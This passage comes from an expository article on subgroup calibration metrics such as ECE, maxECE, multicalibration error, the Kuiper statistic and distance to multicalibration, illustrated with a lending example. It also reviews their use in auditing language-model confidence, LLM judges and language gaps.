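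Finally, an auditor can set a minimum group size according to how much noise is acceptable. With ten equally filled bins and evenly spread scores, a calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.05 in a group of 400 people and about 0.02 in a group of 2,500. In a group of 10, the minimum that Guy and colleagues suggest for their own metric, it would be about 0.3. A cutoff of 2,500 would exclude every subgroup in the smallest of Hansen and colleagues' datasets, whose test set has about 2,200 people. For groups below the cutoff, the auditor can still report the number of people and the range of errors that the data can't rule out, so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for good calibration.

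## How much should a subgroup's size count?

A minimum group size makes size an all-or-nothing matter: a group just above the cutoff counts in full, and a group just below it doesn't count at all. The metrics can also weight groups by size more gradually. Each takes a group's own calibration error, multiplies it by some power of the group's mass, and reports the largest result:

weighted error of g = μ_g^a × subgroup ECE of g

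If each subgroup's ECE is multiplied by its mass raised to the power a, the largest value at a = 1 is the version of multicalibration error (MC) that sums over bins. At a = 0, mass has no effect and the largest value is maxECE. Setting a = 1/2 multiplies by the square root of mass, which is roughly the same as weighting by signal-to-noise ratio.

In the lending example, group A has a mass of 0.9 and an ECE of 0.02, and group B has a mass of 0.1 and an ECE of 0.18. The last column shows how large the ECE of a group with 1% of the population would have to be to count as much as an ECE of 0.02 for everyone:

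| Weight | Group A | Group B | ECE needed in a 1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mass (a = 1) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 2.00 (impossible) |
| Square root (a = 1/2) | 0.019 | 0.057 | 0.20 |
| None (a = 0) | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.02 |

### The case for each weight

Weighting each group's error by its full size suits someone who cares about total error. Correcting group A's scores would reduce the lender's total error as much as correcting group B's, so the two groups should tie for this purpose. Full weighting also keeps the metric measurable when a group is extremely rare, because the group's weighted error can't exceed its share of the population.

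One objection is that this precision comes from giving the group almost no weight. An auditor can respond by setting a stricter limit. Keeping every fully weighted error below 0.0005 guarantees an ECE of at most 0.05 in every group with at least 1% of the population. However, the same limit would require an ECE below 0.0006 for group A, which is far stricter than anyone needs.

If size has no weight, an error in a minority member's score counts as much as an error in anyone else's. An applicant whose score is off by 18 percentage points has the same complaint whether 100 or 100,000 other people share it. But estimates for small groups are noisy, so auditors who use maxECE set a minimum mass. Size then matters again, because groups below the cutoff get a weight of 0 and those above it get a weight of 1.

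Weighting by the square root of mass ranks groups by the strength of the evidence that the model is miscalibrated for them. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of people in a group, so this weighting makes them comparable across groups of different sizes. For the lender, the measured ECE is 1.2 times what chance alone would produce on average for group A and 3.5 times for group B. B's figure is about three times A's, as in the square-root row of the table.

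But the strength of the evidence for an error doesn't measure how severe the error is, and the weighting still discounts small groups when noise is no longer a problem. If the lender had 100 million applicants with the same repayment rates, group B's 18-point gap would be beyond doubt, yet its weighted error would still be 0.057.

A second argument for the square root doesn't depend on noise. The version of MC that squares the gaps measures how much the model's mean squared error would fall if the lender corrected each group's scores. The square roots of its values for A and B are also 0.019 and 0.057, and the match is exact here because each group's gap is the same size at both scores. Square-root weighting therefore ranks the two groups by how much accuracy the lender would gain from correcting their scores. This is a good reason for a developer to use it, but it doesn't answer the complaint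 of someone in group B.

### A tolerance that depends on size

*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) introduced a square-root guarantee for learning algorithms, which keeps every cell residual |m(g,b)| below ε × √μ_g. The limit is therefore stricter for small groups, whereas earlier algorithms used the same tolerance ε for every cell.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and a group makes up 1% of the population. A constant tolerance allows residuals of up to 0.01. No cell in the group can have a larger residual, so the tolerance guarantees nothing about the group's calibration. The square-root tolerance is 0.001, so no single score bin can add more than 0.10 to the group's ECE.

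The stricter guarantee needs about 1/ε times as much data. *MCGrad* overlooks this when it describes the guarantee as achievable "with no extra requirements".

Guy and colleagues built a metric on the same idea and write that Haghtalab and colleagues proved the weighting to be essential. The theorem on square-root tolerances shows that an algorithm can meet a size-dependent limit, but not that an audit has to weight groups in the same way. Guy and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence for that weighting.

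### The Kuiper statistic

Their metric replaces ECE with a measure that needs no bins. Sort the members of group k by score, from lowest to highest, and keep a running total of their residuals, divided by the size of the group:

C_j = (1/n_k) × the sum of (y − f(x)) over the j members with the lowest scores

These running totals are called *cumulative differences*. If the model is calibrated, they fluctuate around zero. They rise where the scores are too low and fall where the scores are too high. The *Kuiper statistic* D_k is the distance between the highest and lowest points of this path, including its start at zero. It equals the largest absolute total residual over any interval of scores, divided by the size of the group. It is therefore a witness-based error, computed inside one group, in which each witness selects an interval of scores.

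In the lending example, treating applicants with the same score as a single step, group A's total rises to 9/900 = 0.01 after the applicants with a score of 0.3 and returns to zero after those with 0.7, so its Kuiper statistic is 0.01. Group B's total falls to −9/100 = −0.09 and then returns to zero, so its statistic is 0.09. Each statistic is half its group's ECE, because the errors at 0.3 and 0.7 have opposite signs and would cancel if one interval covered them both.

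The next step is to work out how large the statistic would be by chance. If each label were a random draw with the probability given by the score, the end of the path would have a standard deviation of

σ_k = √(the sum of f(x) × (1 − f(x)) over the group) / n_k

For a calibrated model, D_k is on average at most about 1.6 × σ_k, and it approaches this value in large groups. Guy and colleagues then define

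M = the largest value of D_k × σ_0 / σ_k over all groups k

where group 0 is the full population. The factor σ_0 gives the full population a weight of 1, so M can't be smaller than the population's own Kuiper statistic.

When scores are distributed similarly in the group and the population, σ_0/σ_k is the square root of the group's share of the sample. For the lender, the weighted values are 0.0095 for group A and 0.028 for group B, so M is 0.028.

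The weight also depends on the scores. Suppose two groups are the same size, but everyone in one scores 0.5 and everyone in the other scores 0.01. The standard deviation is five times smaller in the second group, so its errors get five times the weight. This makes sense as a measure of evidence, because a gap of five points is much more surprising when the event should almost never happen. One drawback is that an organisation can lower a group's weight by collecting less data about it.

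The choice of statistic can matter as much as the choice of weight. Group B's Kuiper statistic is 1.96 times its standard deviation, a level that a calibrated model would reach in more than one sample in 20. A calibrated model would produce an ECE as large as group B's in fewer than one sample in 1,000. Group B's errors change direction, and the Kuiper statistic is better at finding errors that run in one direction over a range of scores.

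### What happens without the weighting?

Guy and colleagues tested the effect of the weights by removing them and reporting the largest D_k instead. In one experiment, they used census survey data on 134,094 households in California. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees to predict whether a household had a tablet computer, then recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a single rising step curve to everyone's scores. They held out a quarter of the data for testing.

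The procedure used repeated random splits to generate about 1,000 groups of at least ten households each. Some attributes, such as the county, have no natural order and therefore no meaningful median to split at, so the procedure shuffled their categories before each new series of splits.

| Measure | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Kuiper statistic for the full population | 0.0567 | 0.0037 |
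| M | 0.0567 | 0.0174 |
| Largest Kuiper statistic, unweighted | 0.407 | 0.535 |

Recalibration brought the population's error down to the level expected from chance and cut M by more than two-thirds, but the unweighted maximum rose by almost a third. In the groups that produced the unweighted maximum before and after recalibration, a calibrated model would have had an average Kuiper statistic of about 0.20 and 0.19, respectively. Values two or three times as high are not very surprising when each is the largest of 1,000 and many of the groups may contain only a few dozen households.

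The pattern was similar in data on 80,796 donors to a veterans' organisation, where the task was to predict which donors the organisation classed as "star donors". For the same kind of model, isotonic regression reduced the population's Kuiper statistic from 0.089 to 0.007 and M from 0.090 to 0.015, but the unweighted maximum rose from 0.39 to 0.42. Guy and colleagues call the unweighted maximum "completely useless". It was between 0.23 and 0.62 in all 72 combinations of model, recalibration method and prediction task.

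That verdict is convincing for a thousand automatically generated groups with as few as ten members. It applies less clearly to audits like those of Hansen and colleagues, which use short lists of larger groups. Noise still affects maxECE there, but it is less likely to produce an extreme value when there are fewer groups.

The table also shows the main weakness of M. Before recalibration, it equalled the Kuiper statistic for the whole population, so it gave no information about any smaller group. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting suppresses the errors of small groups when the model is far from calibrated. They argue that this matches how developers work, since they usually fix gross problems before finer ones. This is reasonable for a developer who will keep improving the model, but a regulator who sees it only once, before those repairs, could miss a serious error in a minority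 group.

Even when M identifies a small group, the result can be hard to use. In a separate analysis of Orange County alone, the worst group after recalibration was defined by splits on the household's language, the sexes of the householders, whether the survey had filled in a missing answer about having a telephone, and two columns of sampling weights. It is hard to say who these people are or why a model would treat them unfairly.

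### How Meta uses the metric

*MCGrad* describes a post-processing algorithm that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The algorithm trains decision trees to correct a model's scores, using the current scores as one of the inputs. It then repeats this on the corrected scores until the predictions stop improving on held-out data. Engineers choose which features to protect but don't have to list any groups.

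The paper measures multicalibration with a variant of M that omits σ_0 and reports the largest D_k/σ_k. It calls this the *sigma scale*, in contrast to the *absolute scale* of D_k itself. The absolute scale shows how large an error is, and the sigma scale shows how strong the evidence for it is. For example, an error of 0.05 might be 20 standard deviations for one model but only 2 for another, where it could easily be due to chance.

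Values on the sigma scale are not comparable between datasets of different sizes. For the same true miscalibration, a dataset 100 times as large gives a value about ten times as high.

The documentation in Meta's library suggests that values above 2 on this scale indicate miscalibration. This threshold is too low for a maximum over many groups. According to the library's formula for p-values, a calibrated model exceeds 2 in about 18% of samples even with one large group. With 1,000 separate groups, its largest value would typically be about 3.8. *MCGrad* treats a value of 3.9 on one benchmark as weak evidence of miscalibration.

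On 11 benchmark datasets, the algorithm reduced the sigma-scale error by an average of 56%, measured on a large set of automatically generated groups. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10%, and the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues by 1%. On short lists of groups chosen by hand, the algorithm's average reduction was 54%, compared with 51% for the best alternative, which had access to the list.

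Meta's engineers also used the metric to choose the algorithm's default settings. They picked the settings with the lowest average error across 35 internal datasets, considering only settings that never made the model's predictions worse on two standard measures of performance.

In live tests, the algorithm beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. On a second platform, it improved the overall ECE of 86% of 120 models. However, the published production results do not include error measurements for subgroups, so the evidence that the algorithm improves multicalibration comes from the benchmarks.

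### Dividing by the outcome rate

A gap of five percentage points means something different for a common outcome than for a rare one. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2022), in *Proportional Multicalibration*, therefore scale each error by how often the outcome happens, instead of by the group's mass. In every cell with enough people, they require

|observed rate − mean score| ≤ α × observed rate

By comparison, with an ordinary tolerance of 0.05, the true rate among people with a score of 0.9 could be as low as 0.85, an error of about 6% of the true rate. Among people with a score of 0.3, the true rate could be as low as 0.25, an error of 20%.

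The difference matters to a doctor who compares patients with the same score. With a tolerance of 0.05, patients who score 0.1 could have a 15% chance of the outcome in one group and a 5% chance in another, a ratio of 3. A doctor who noticed this could reasonably stop trusting low scores for one of the groups. At a score of 0.9, the ratio is at most 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. Under the proportional requirement, the ratio is at most (1 + α)/(1 − α) at every score, or about 1.2 when α is 0.1.

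In the lending example, both of group B's cells have a gap of 0.18, but their proportional errors differ widely. At a score of 0.3, 12% repay, so the error is 0.18/0.12 = 150% of the observed rate. At a score of 0.7, 88% repay, so the error is 0.18/0.88, or about 20%.

These percentages depend on which outcome the lender labels 1. If the model predicted default instead of repayment, the two percentages would swap, even though the predictions would carry the same information. A proportional error is therefore most useful when one outcome is clearly the one that matters, such as a death or a hospital admission.

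Dividing by a small rate also magnifies noise, and the proportional error is undefined when nobody in a cell has the outcome. La Cava and colleagues' algorithm skips cells whose observed rate is below a floor of 0.001 or 0.01. Guy and colleagues suggest a similar measure that divides by the score, which is known in advance, and also include a floor.

La Cava and colleagues tested their method on emergency department records, using it to predict which patients the hospital would admit. Admission rates ranged from 10% for Hispanic women to 42% for white men and 87% for men whose race was unknown. A five-percentage-point error would be half the admission rate for Hispanic women but only 12% of the rate for white men.

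They post-processed logistic regression and random forest models on 100 random splits of the data. The proportional method reduced the largest proportional error by 40% for logistic regression and 79% for the random forests, and changed the AUROC by less than 0.1%. For the random forests, it even reduced the largest absolute error slightly more than ordinary multicalibration did (23% against 19%).

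An obvious alternative is to keep the ordinary method and choose a stricter tolerance. La Cava and colleagues tried tolerances as low as 0.001, and this did help, but it took more work and never quite caught up:

| Model | Method | Best proportional error | Median number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 0.334 | 376 |
| Logistic regression | Proportional | 0.287 | 52 |
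| Random forest | Ordinary | 0.356 | 504 |
| Random forest | Proportional | 0.325 | 188 |

Even in the best of these results, the scores in at least one cell differ from the admission rate by about 29% of that rate. The experiment also covers only one dataset, with unusually large differences in admission rates between groups.

Proportional errors account for how rare an outcome is, but they don't settle how much a group's size should count. An auditor could combine them with any of the three weights. Meta's library can report its metric as a percentage of the overall outcome rate, but this doesn't change which group is worst because it divides every group's error by the same number.

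### Between the average and the maximum

Once the auditor has chosen a weight, the groups' errors still have to become a single number. Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, ask which ways of combining them are reasonable. They propose five conditions:

- If no group's error falls, the combined error can't fall.
- Adding the same amount to every group's error adds that amount to the combined error.
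- Multiplying every group's error by a positive number multiplies the combined error by that number.
- If each group's error is the sum of two parts, the combined error is at most the sum of the combined errors for the two parts.
- Only the distribution of errors matters, and not which group has which error.

The average and the maximum both satisfy these conditions, and they are the two ends of a family of measures. The basic members come from finance, where they are called *conditional value at risk*. Each averages a chosen share of the errors, starting from the worst. If the share is 100%, this is the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks towards zero, it becomes the maximum.

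Unlike maxECE, the options in between can fall when groups other than the worst one improve. If nine of ten groups improve from 0.17 to 0.02 while the tenth stays at 0.18, the average of the worst two falls from 0.175 to 0.10.

An auditor can also account for size by averaging the error over the worst-served share of people instead of over groups. For the lender, the worst-served 10% of applicants are exactly group B, so their average error is 0.18. The average is 0.10 for the worst-served 20% and 0.036 for everyone. If group B made up only 1% of applicants, the average for the worst-served 10% would also be 0.036. The chosen share works like a minimum group size without a sudden cutoff. A group at least that large can count in full, and a smaller group's influence shrinks gradually with its size.

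Weighting by size has another advantage when each person belongs to exactly one group. Höltgen and Williamson prove that dividing a group into smaller ones can then never lower the combined error. By contrast, a developer could lower an unweighted average just by subdividing the groups the model serves well. The proof doesn't cover overlapping groups, which most subgroup audits use.

These methods all combine absolute errors, so they measure how good the predictions are rather than how equally the model treats the groups. To measure equal treatment, Höltgen and Williamson recommend keeping the signs of the errors and measuring their spread. At a score of 0.3, the lender's scores are 2 points too low for group A and 18 points too high for group B. The range is 20 points, whatever the sizes of the groups. The standard deviation, weighted by mass, is 6 points, and it would fall to 2 if group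 B made up 1% of the applicants.

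## How are subgroup calibration metrics used on language models?

A language model can answer a question and give a probability that its answer is correct. An auditor can use this probability as the score and set the label to 1 if the answer is correct. The auditor can then compute the cell residuals and all three metrics as before, with answers instead of people as the cases.

A language model's subgroups usually consist of questions or answers, such as questions about medicine, sentences that mention a woman, or answers that are longer than the ones they are compared with, whereas a lender's subgroups consist of the applicants whom a wrong score would harm. The data often doesn't include the people who rely on the language model's answers, in which case the audit can't show whether the model is miscalibrated for users of a particular race or sex.

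### Where do the scores and labels come from?

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes and gives each one a probability, so its confidence is easy to read off. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, explain why free text is harder. Many different sentences can express the same answer, the possible answers are too numerous to add up, and training on human feedback distorts the probabilities. Researchers therefore use several kinds of score:

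- *Token probability* is the probability the model gives to a short answer, such as the letter of an option in a multiple-choice test.
- *Stated confidence* is a percentage that the model writes when a prompt asks for one.
- *Agreement* is the share of repeated attempts that produce the same answer.
- A *separate predictor* estimates from the question and answer how likely the answer is to be right.

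The choice of confidence score can affect which groups look miscalibrated. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares calibration across eight languages. The gaps between languages were narrower with token probabilities and repeated sampling, while stated confidence was less predictable and more sensitive to the language. An audit of the same model could therefore find a disparity with one kind of score and miss it with another.

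The label comes from an answer key for factual questions and from human annotators' judgments for other tasks, where an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the annotators.

### Gendered pronouns

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, tested six open-weight models on sentences with a missing pronoun. In one, a surgeon calls a nurse and instructs "him" or "her" to prepare for surgery. The model's token probabilities determine which pronoun it predicts and how confident it is. Annotators labelled each sentence as male-biased or female-biased by majority vote, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches their label. A low calibration error therefore means that the model's confidence tracks human stereotypes, not that the model is free of them. Sabir and colleagues say that recalibration does not remove bias.

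Their measure, *Gender-ECE*, is a plain average of two errors:

Gender-ECE = ½ × (ECE where the model predicts a male pronoun + ECE where it predicts a female one)

Each half is an ECE relative to the size of its own group, so the measure resembles maxECE with an average in place of the maximum. On Winogender, a set of 720 template sentences, taking the maximum would change which model comes out best:

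| Model | ECE | Gender-ECE | Larger of the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.139 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.099 | 0.138 | 0.200 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.273 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.373 | 0.396 | 0.421 |

GPT-J-6B has the lowest ECE and Gender-ECE, but its calibration error is 0.170 for female pronouns and 0.066 for male ones. When models are ranked by the larger of these two errors, Qwen2.5-7B is best and DeepSeek-8B is almost level. The main finding, that Gemma-2-9B is the worst calibrated, holds under all three measures on this dataset and on the two others, WinoBias and GenderLex.

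The average can also give a lot of weight to a few sentences. On WinoBias, Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.429 overall, 0.438 for male predictions and 0.156 for female ones. The overall ECE can't exceed the average of the two groups' errors weighted by size, so at least 96% of the predictions must have been male. The female ECE was therefore calculated from fewer than 30 of the 771 sentences. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.13 on 30 sentences spread over five bins. Gender-ECE gives this group half the weight, whereas multicalibration error (MC) would give it almost none.

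This also matters for the study's conclusion that larger models are worse calibrated for female pronouns. The female error rose from 0.156 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.381 for Gemma-2-27B, but the 9B figure is very noisy. The error barely changed between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (0.249 and 0.253).

Sabir and colleagues also conclude that most models are less well calibrated on female pronouns. They grouped the sentences by the annotators' choice instead of the model's prediction, and on WinoBias all six models had a higher error for the female group. But an error computed on groups that depend on the label isn't a subgroup ECE, and even a perfectly calibrated model would show errors in these groups. Suppose a model predicts "he" with confidence 0.7 in 100 sentences, and the annotators chose "he" in 70 of them and "she" in 30. The model is calibrated on these sentences, but its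 error is 0.3 in the male group and 0.7 in the female group. When the sentences are grouped by the model's prediction, four of the six models have a higher error for male pronouns on the same dataset.

To show the effect of sample size, Sabir and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of each size from the WinoBias sentences and measured the ECE of DeepSeek-8B:

| Sentences | Average ECE | Standard deviation |
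|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The average ECE rises by only 0.023 in the smallest subsets, because this model's true error is large compared with the noise. The spread is a bigger problem, since with 50 sentences one standard deviation is as large as the difference in ECE between GPT-J-6B and Llama-3.1-8B on the full dataset. The standard deviation for 500 sentences is also too low, because subsets of that size share most of their sentences. With fresh sentences each time, it would be about 0.012.

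The ranking of models changes again when sentences are grouped by the people they mention. On sentences about gay, lesbian, trans and queer people, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest maxECE of the six models (0.586) and Qwen2.5-7B the highest (0.919).

### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better. The score is the judge's confidence in the first answer, and the label is 1 if a human preferred that answer. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats the known biases of such judges as miscalibration within groups. For example, if a judge favours long answers, its scores will be too high when the first answer is longer.

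The groups come from three attributes: which answer is longer, whether either answer comes from the judge's own model family, and the order of the answers. Every comparison has a first and a second answer, so order alone doesn't divide the comparisons into groups. The researchers instead check whether the judge saw the two answers in alphabetical order by the names of the models that wrote them.

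The paper defines a group's bias as the largest gap between the average score and the human preference rate in any band of scores, which is the maximum calibration error inside the group. In its experiments, it instead uses the Kuiper statistic on two scales. One is the sigma scale used by *MCGrad*, and the other is a percentage equal to Guy and colleagues' M divided by how often the label is 1. Both are closest to MC, with intervals of scores as witnesses and a weight that grows with the square root of group size.

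The proposed method, CaLLM, corrects the judge's stated confidence with the MCGrad algorithm. The algorithm receives the original score and a compressed numerical representation of how the two answers differ, but no list of groups. These are the errors for answer length on the percentage scale, with Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge:

| Correction | PKU (73,900 pairs) | Arena (53,800) | PPE (10,200) | RewardBench (3,000) |
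|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 13.1 |
| Platt scaling | 18.6 | 9.5 | 11.7 | 10.3 |
| Group-based logistic regression | 17.7 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| Grouped linear binning | 16.9 | 8.7 | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| MCGrad | 5.6 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| MCGrad, with the groups supplied | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Platt scaling ignores groups. The next two methods correct scores by group, but the researchers gave them groups of similar texts, which are unlikely to separate long answers from short ones, so their weak results may be due more to the groups than to the algorithms. For the other two attributes, the methods' results were much closer, and on Arena the logistic regression had a lower error for model family than MCGrad (2.0 against 2.6). Overall, MCGrad had the lowest percentage error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and attribute.

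MCGrad can correct a group's scores without identifying the group. The paper proves that the remaining bias depends partly on how much of the judge's error the representation misses, multiplied by how much of the group membership it misses. This product is small if either factor is small. On PKU, the representation predicted the order groups no better than chance, but the order error still fell from 12.3% to 2.8%.

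The ranking of correction methods can depend on the error scale. When RewardBench is grouped by model family, MCGrad has the lowest percentage error of the five methods, 5.2% against 5.9% for the next best. On the sigma scale it has the highest error, 2.8 against 2.2 for that method. MCGrad's corrected scores are closer to 0 and 1, where the sigma scale gives more weight to an error of the same size. MaxECE could also change the ranking, because it would give full weight to small groups, such as pairs of answers with exactly the same length.

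The corrections also made the judge more accurate, by 4.6 percentage points on average.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied multicalibration to language-model confidence in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). They repeatedly correct an initial confidence score for the topics on which it is miscalibrated, without changing the language model.

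In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) add groups based on how the model reasoned. They had Qwen3-8B answer questions from four benchmarks, then asked it in a separate prompt whether each answer was correct. The initial score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". A second model, Gemma4-31B, read each reasoning trace and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or corrects an earlier claim. Each question defines a group.

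These groups can reveal miscalibration within a topic that looks well calibrated overall. For 87 answers about computer security with corrected scores between 0.7 and 0.8, the average score was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% for the 34 answers where several possible answers were seriously considered in the reasoning, compared with 90.6% for the other 53, even though the two sets had almost identical average scores.

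Fedorova and colleagues measure a group's error by its average squared gap, without multiplying by the group's mass, so the worst topic's error is similar to maxECE but with squared gaps. The correction algorithm, however, multiplies each group's error by its mass, as in a squared version of MC, and stops when every product is below a tolerance. It can therefore leave larger errors in small topics, and the worst-topic figure reflects those errors in full.

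The table shows results for two benchmarks, with the mean squared error of the scores beside the worst topic's calibration error:

| Groups used in the correction | MMLU, mean squared error | MMLU, worst topic | PopQA, mean squared error | PopQA, worst topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.748 |
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.061 | 0.148 | 0.436 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.031 | 0.114 | 0.090 |
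| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.029 | 0.125 | 0.192 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.030 | 0.109 | 0.096 |

Adding reasoning groups to topic groups reduced the mean squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on the four benchmarks. Reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, although the algorithm wasn't given the topics. In the six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues plot, a correction that didn't use groups left the highest scores too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't, so the same adjustment for expressed uncertainty could help in all six.

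The worst-topic figures are harder to interpret. A squared error of 0.090 corresponds to a typical gap of 30 percentage points, so even the best correction on PopQA left one topic badly calibrated or badly measured. On MMLU, a topic with 1% of the test data has about 41 answers. With ten evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated predictor would have a squared error of about 0.03 on such a topic by chance alone, so the last three rows can't be told apart.

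A method can also be more accurate overall but have worse calibration on its worst group. When Fedorova and colleagues applied their approach to unsafe responses, adding five questions about safety reasoning to the topics lowered the mean squared error from 0.107 to 0.102 but raised the worst-topic calibration error from 0.068 to 0.106.

A correction may not work on new questions either. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 21% of PopQA questions and 83% of MMLU questions. A topic-and-reasoning correction fitted on PopQA raised the mean squared error on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.269.

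### Languages and dialects

An audit of calibration by language has to separate the effect of language from the effect of task. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a model for 27 European languages, reports a low pooled calibration error. The error within individual data sources averaged 0.035, more than twice the pooled figure, because overconfidence on some sources offset underconfidence on others in the pooled figure. Errors for individual languages reached 0.067, largely because the languages had different tasks.

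One test used matching questions in 26 languages, with 400 questions per language. The gap between average confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.015 across languages, close to the roughly 0.014 that sampling noise alone would produce. But this test, like multiaccuracy, compares only averages, so maxECE could still be high.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compares English with 16 African languages on translations of the same questions. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test with 500 questions per language, stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages but not in English. The paper measures calibration using ECE with 15 equal-count bins, which is a subgroup ECE when computed for one language. Taking the maximum over the 16 languages would require care, because even a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores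 would have a measured ECE of about 0.03 to 0.06 in each language, depending on how much its answers agree across four orderings of the same question's options.

Grimbly also measured the share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its English error rate. This share was 7.6%. Recalibrating each language separately lowered ECE but didn't change the share, because the model was still most confident about the same answers.

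There is less evidence on dialects. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tests 22 models on a task in Indian English. The researchers expected Jev, a model trained on commercial decisions, to be unusually badly calibrated on this task. Its calibration error was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven related tasks. The next-best model's error was 0.181. With 266 items in ten evenly filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.06, so Jev's error could be entirely noise. The other models' errors are too large to be explained this way. The related tasks differ from this one in more than dialect, so a direct test would need the same items in Indian English and in another variety.

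## What can low scores on all three metrics still hide?

ECE, maxECE and multicalibration error (MC) can all be close to zero even when nearly every score is far from the truth. Suppose a lender has a northern and a southern branch, each with as many women as men, and gives every applicant a score of 0.5:

| Applicants | Share | Score | True chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern women | 25% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
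| Northern men | 25% | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Southern women | 25% | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Southern men | 25% | 0.5 | 0.24 |

An auditor lists four subgroups: women, men, northerners and southerners. On average, women and northerners each repay 50% of the time, men and southerners each repay 52%, and all applicants together repay 51%. With unlimited data, the ECE is therefore 0.01, the maxECE is 0.02, and MC with single-bin tests is 0.01, even though every score is wrong by at least 26 percentage points.

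### A small error can need a large repair

The distance to calibration is the smallest average change in a model's scores that would make the model perfectly calibrated for one population.

Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, describes an easy way to list the calibrated predictors. Every calibrated predictor divides the cases into sets and gives everyone in a set that set's outcome rate, and any division produces a calibrated predictor. The lender's men come in two types, so a calibrated predictor either gives all men 0.52 or gives northern men 0.80 and southern men 0.24. The first option is closer to the current score of 0.5, so the distance to calibration among men is 0.02.

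Derhake, Devic and colleagues, in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, study two ways to extend this distance to many groups. The first is the *worst-group distance*:

wdMC(f) = the largest value of μ_g × (distance to calibration inside g) over the listed groups

For the lender this is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. A tiny adjustment may still not be enough, because the worst-group distance is measured for each group separately and the repairs for different groups can conflict.

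To calibrate its predictions for the north, the lender must give northern men either 0.50 (the same as northern women) or 0.80. To calibrate its predictions for men, it must give them either 0.52 (the same as southern men) or 0.80. Only 0.80 works for both groups. Northern women must then get 0.20, southern men 0.24 and southern women 0.80. The only predictor calibrated in all four groups is therefore the one that gives everyone their true probability.

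The second extension, the *distance to multicalibration* (dMC), is the distance to the nearest predictor that is calibrated in every listed group at once. For the lender, it is the average of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.26, which is 0.29, or 29 times the worst-group distance.

The example adapts one by Derhake and colleagues, which has three types of people and two overlapping groups. With one choice of numbers, their example has a worst-group distance of 0.033 and a distance to multicalibration of 0.33. Its overall ECE of 0.13 would reveal a problem, but adding the fourth type of applicant removes this warning.

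Derhake and colleagues also prove that a model can get stuck. For any small enough error ε, some predictor has a worst-group distance of at most ε, and no small change can improve it. Every predictor with half that error or less is far away, and the gap doesn't shrink as ε does. The lender has a similar problem. While northern men's score stays near 0.5, it must be at least 0.01 away from at least one of 0.50 and 0.52. Northern men are a quarter of all applicants, so the worst-group distance can't fall below 0.0025. To do better, the lender must change its scores by at least 0.28 on average.

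A worst-group error of 0.01 is therefore not evidence that the model needs only a slight correction. This is consistent with the guarantees for post-processing algorithms, which cover reaching a low error but not keeping the scores close to their original values. A large correction isn't necessarily bad for the people scored, since in this case it would give them accurate scores.

### Why can't an auditor measure the distance to multicalibration?

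The distance to multicalibration looks like a better metric because it directly measures how much a predictor must change to become multicalibrated. Derhake and colleagues also prove that if a predictor isn't already multicalibrated, some small change always brings it closer.

However, no finite amount of data is enough to estimate this distance in general. Suppose southern men's true chance of repaying is 0.20 instead of 0.24. All four groups then repay 50% of the time, so a score of 0.5 for everyone is multicalibrated and the distance is 0. If the true chance is 0.2001, the conflict over northern men's score returns and the distance jumps to about 0.30.

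To distinguish these two cases, the auditor has to know southern men's repayment rate to within 0.0001, which would take a sample of more than 16 million southern men. Whatever the sample size, some differences are too small to detect. Derhake and colleagues show that the problem remains even when the list of groups includes the whole population and the complement of every group. It also affects the distances to two weaker conditions, one of which is low-degree multicalibration.

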